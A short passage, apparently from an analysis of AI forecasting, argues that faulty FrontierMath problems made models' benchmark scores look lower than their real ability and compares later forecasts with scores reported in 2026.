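Faulty problems in FrontierMath, which nobody knew of at the time, partly explain why the optimistic forecasts were too high. If between a third and 43% of the problems were faulty, and models could get no credit for them, a score of 40.7% means that models solved between 61% and 71% of the sound ones. In that case, the forecasts of 65% and 75% were much closer to what models could do than to the score.

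The same ambiguity affects a later forecast. In October 2025, Epoch AI projected a score of 70% for the first half of 2026. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% on the old problems in early 2026, and Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the corrected ones around the middle of the year.
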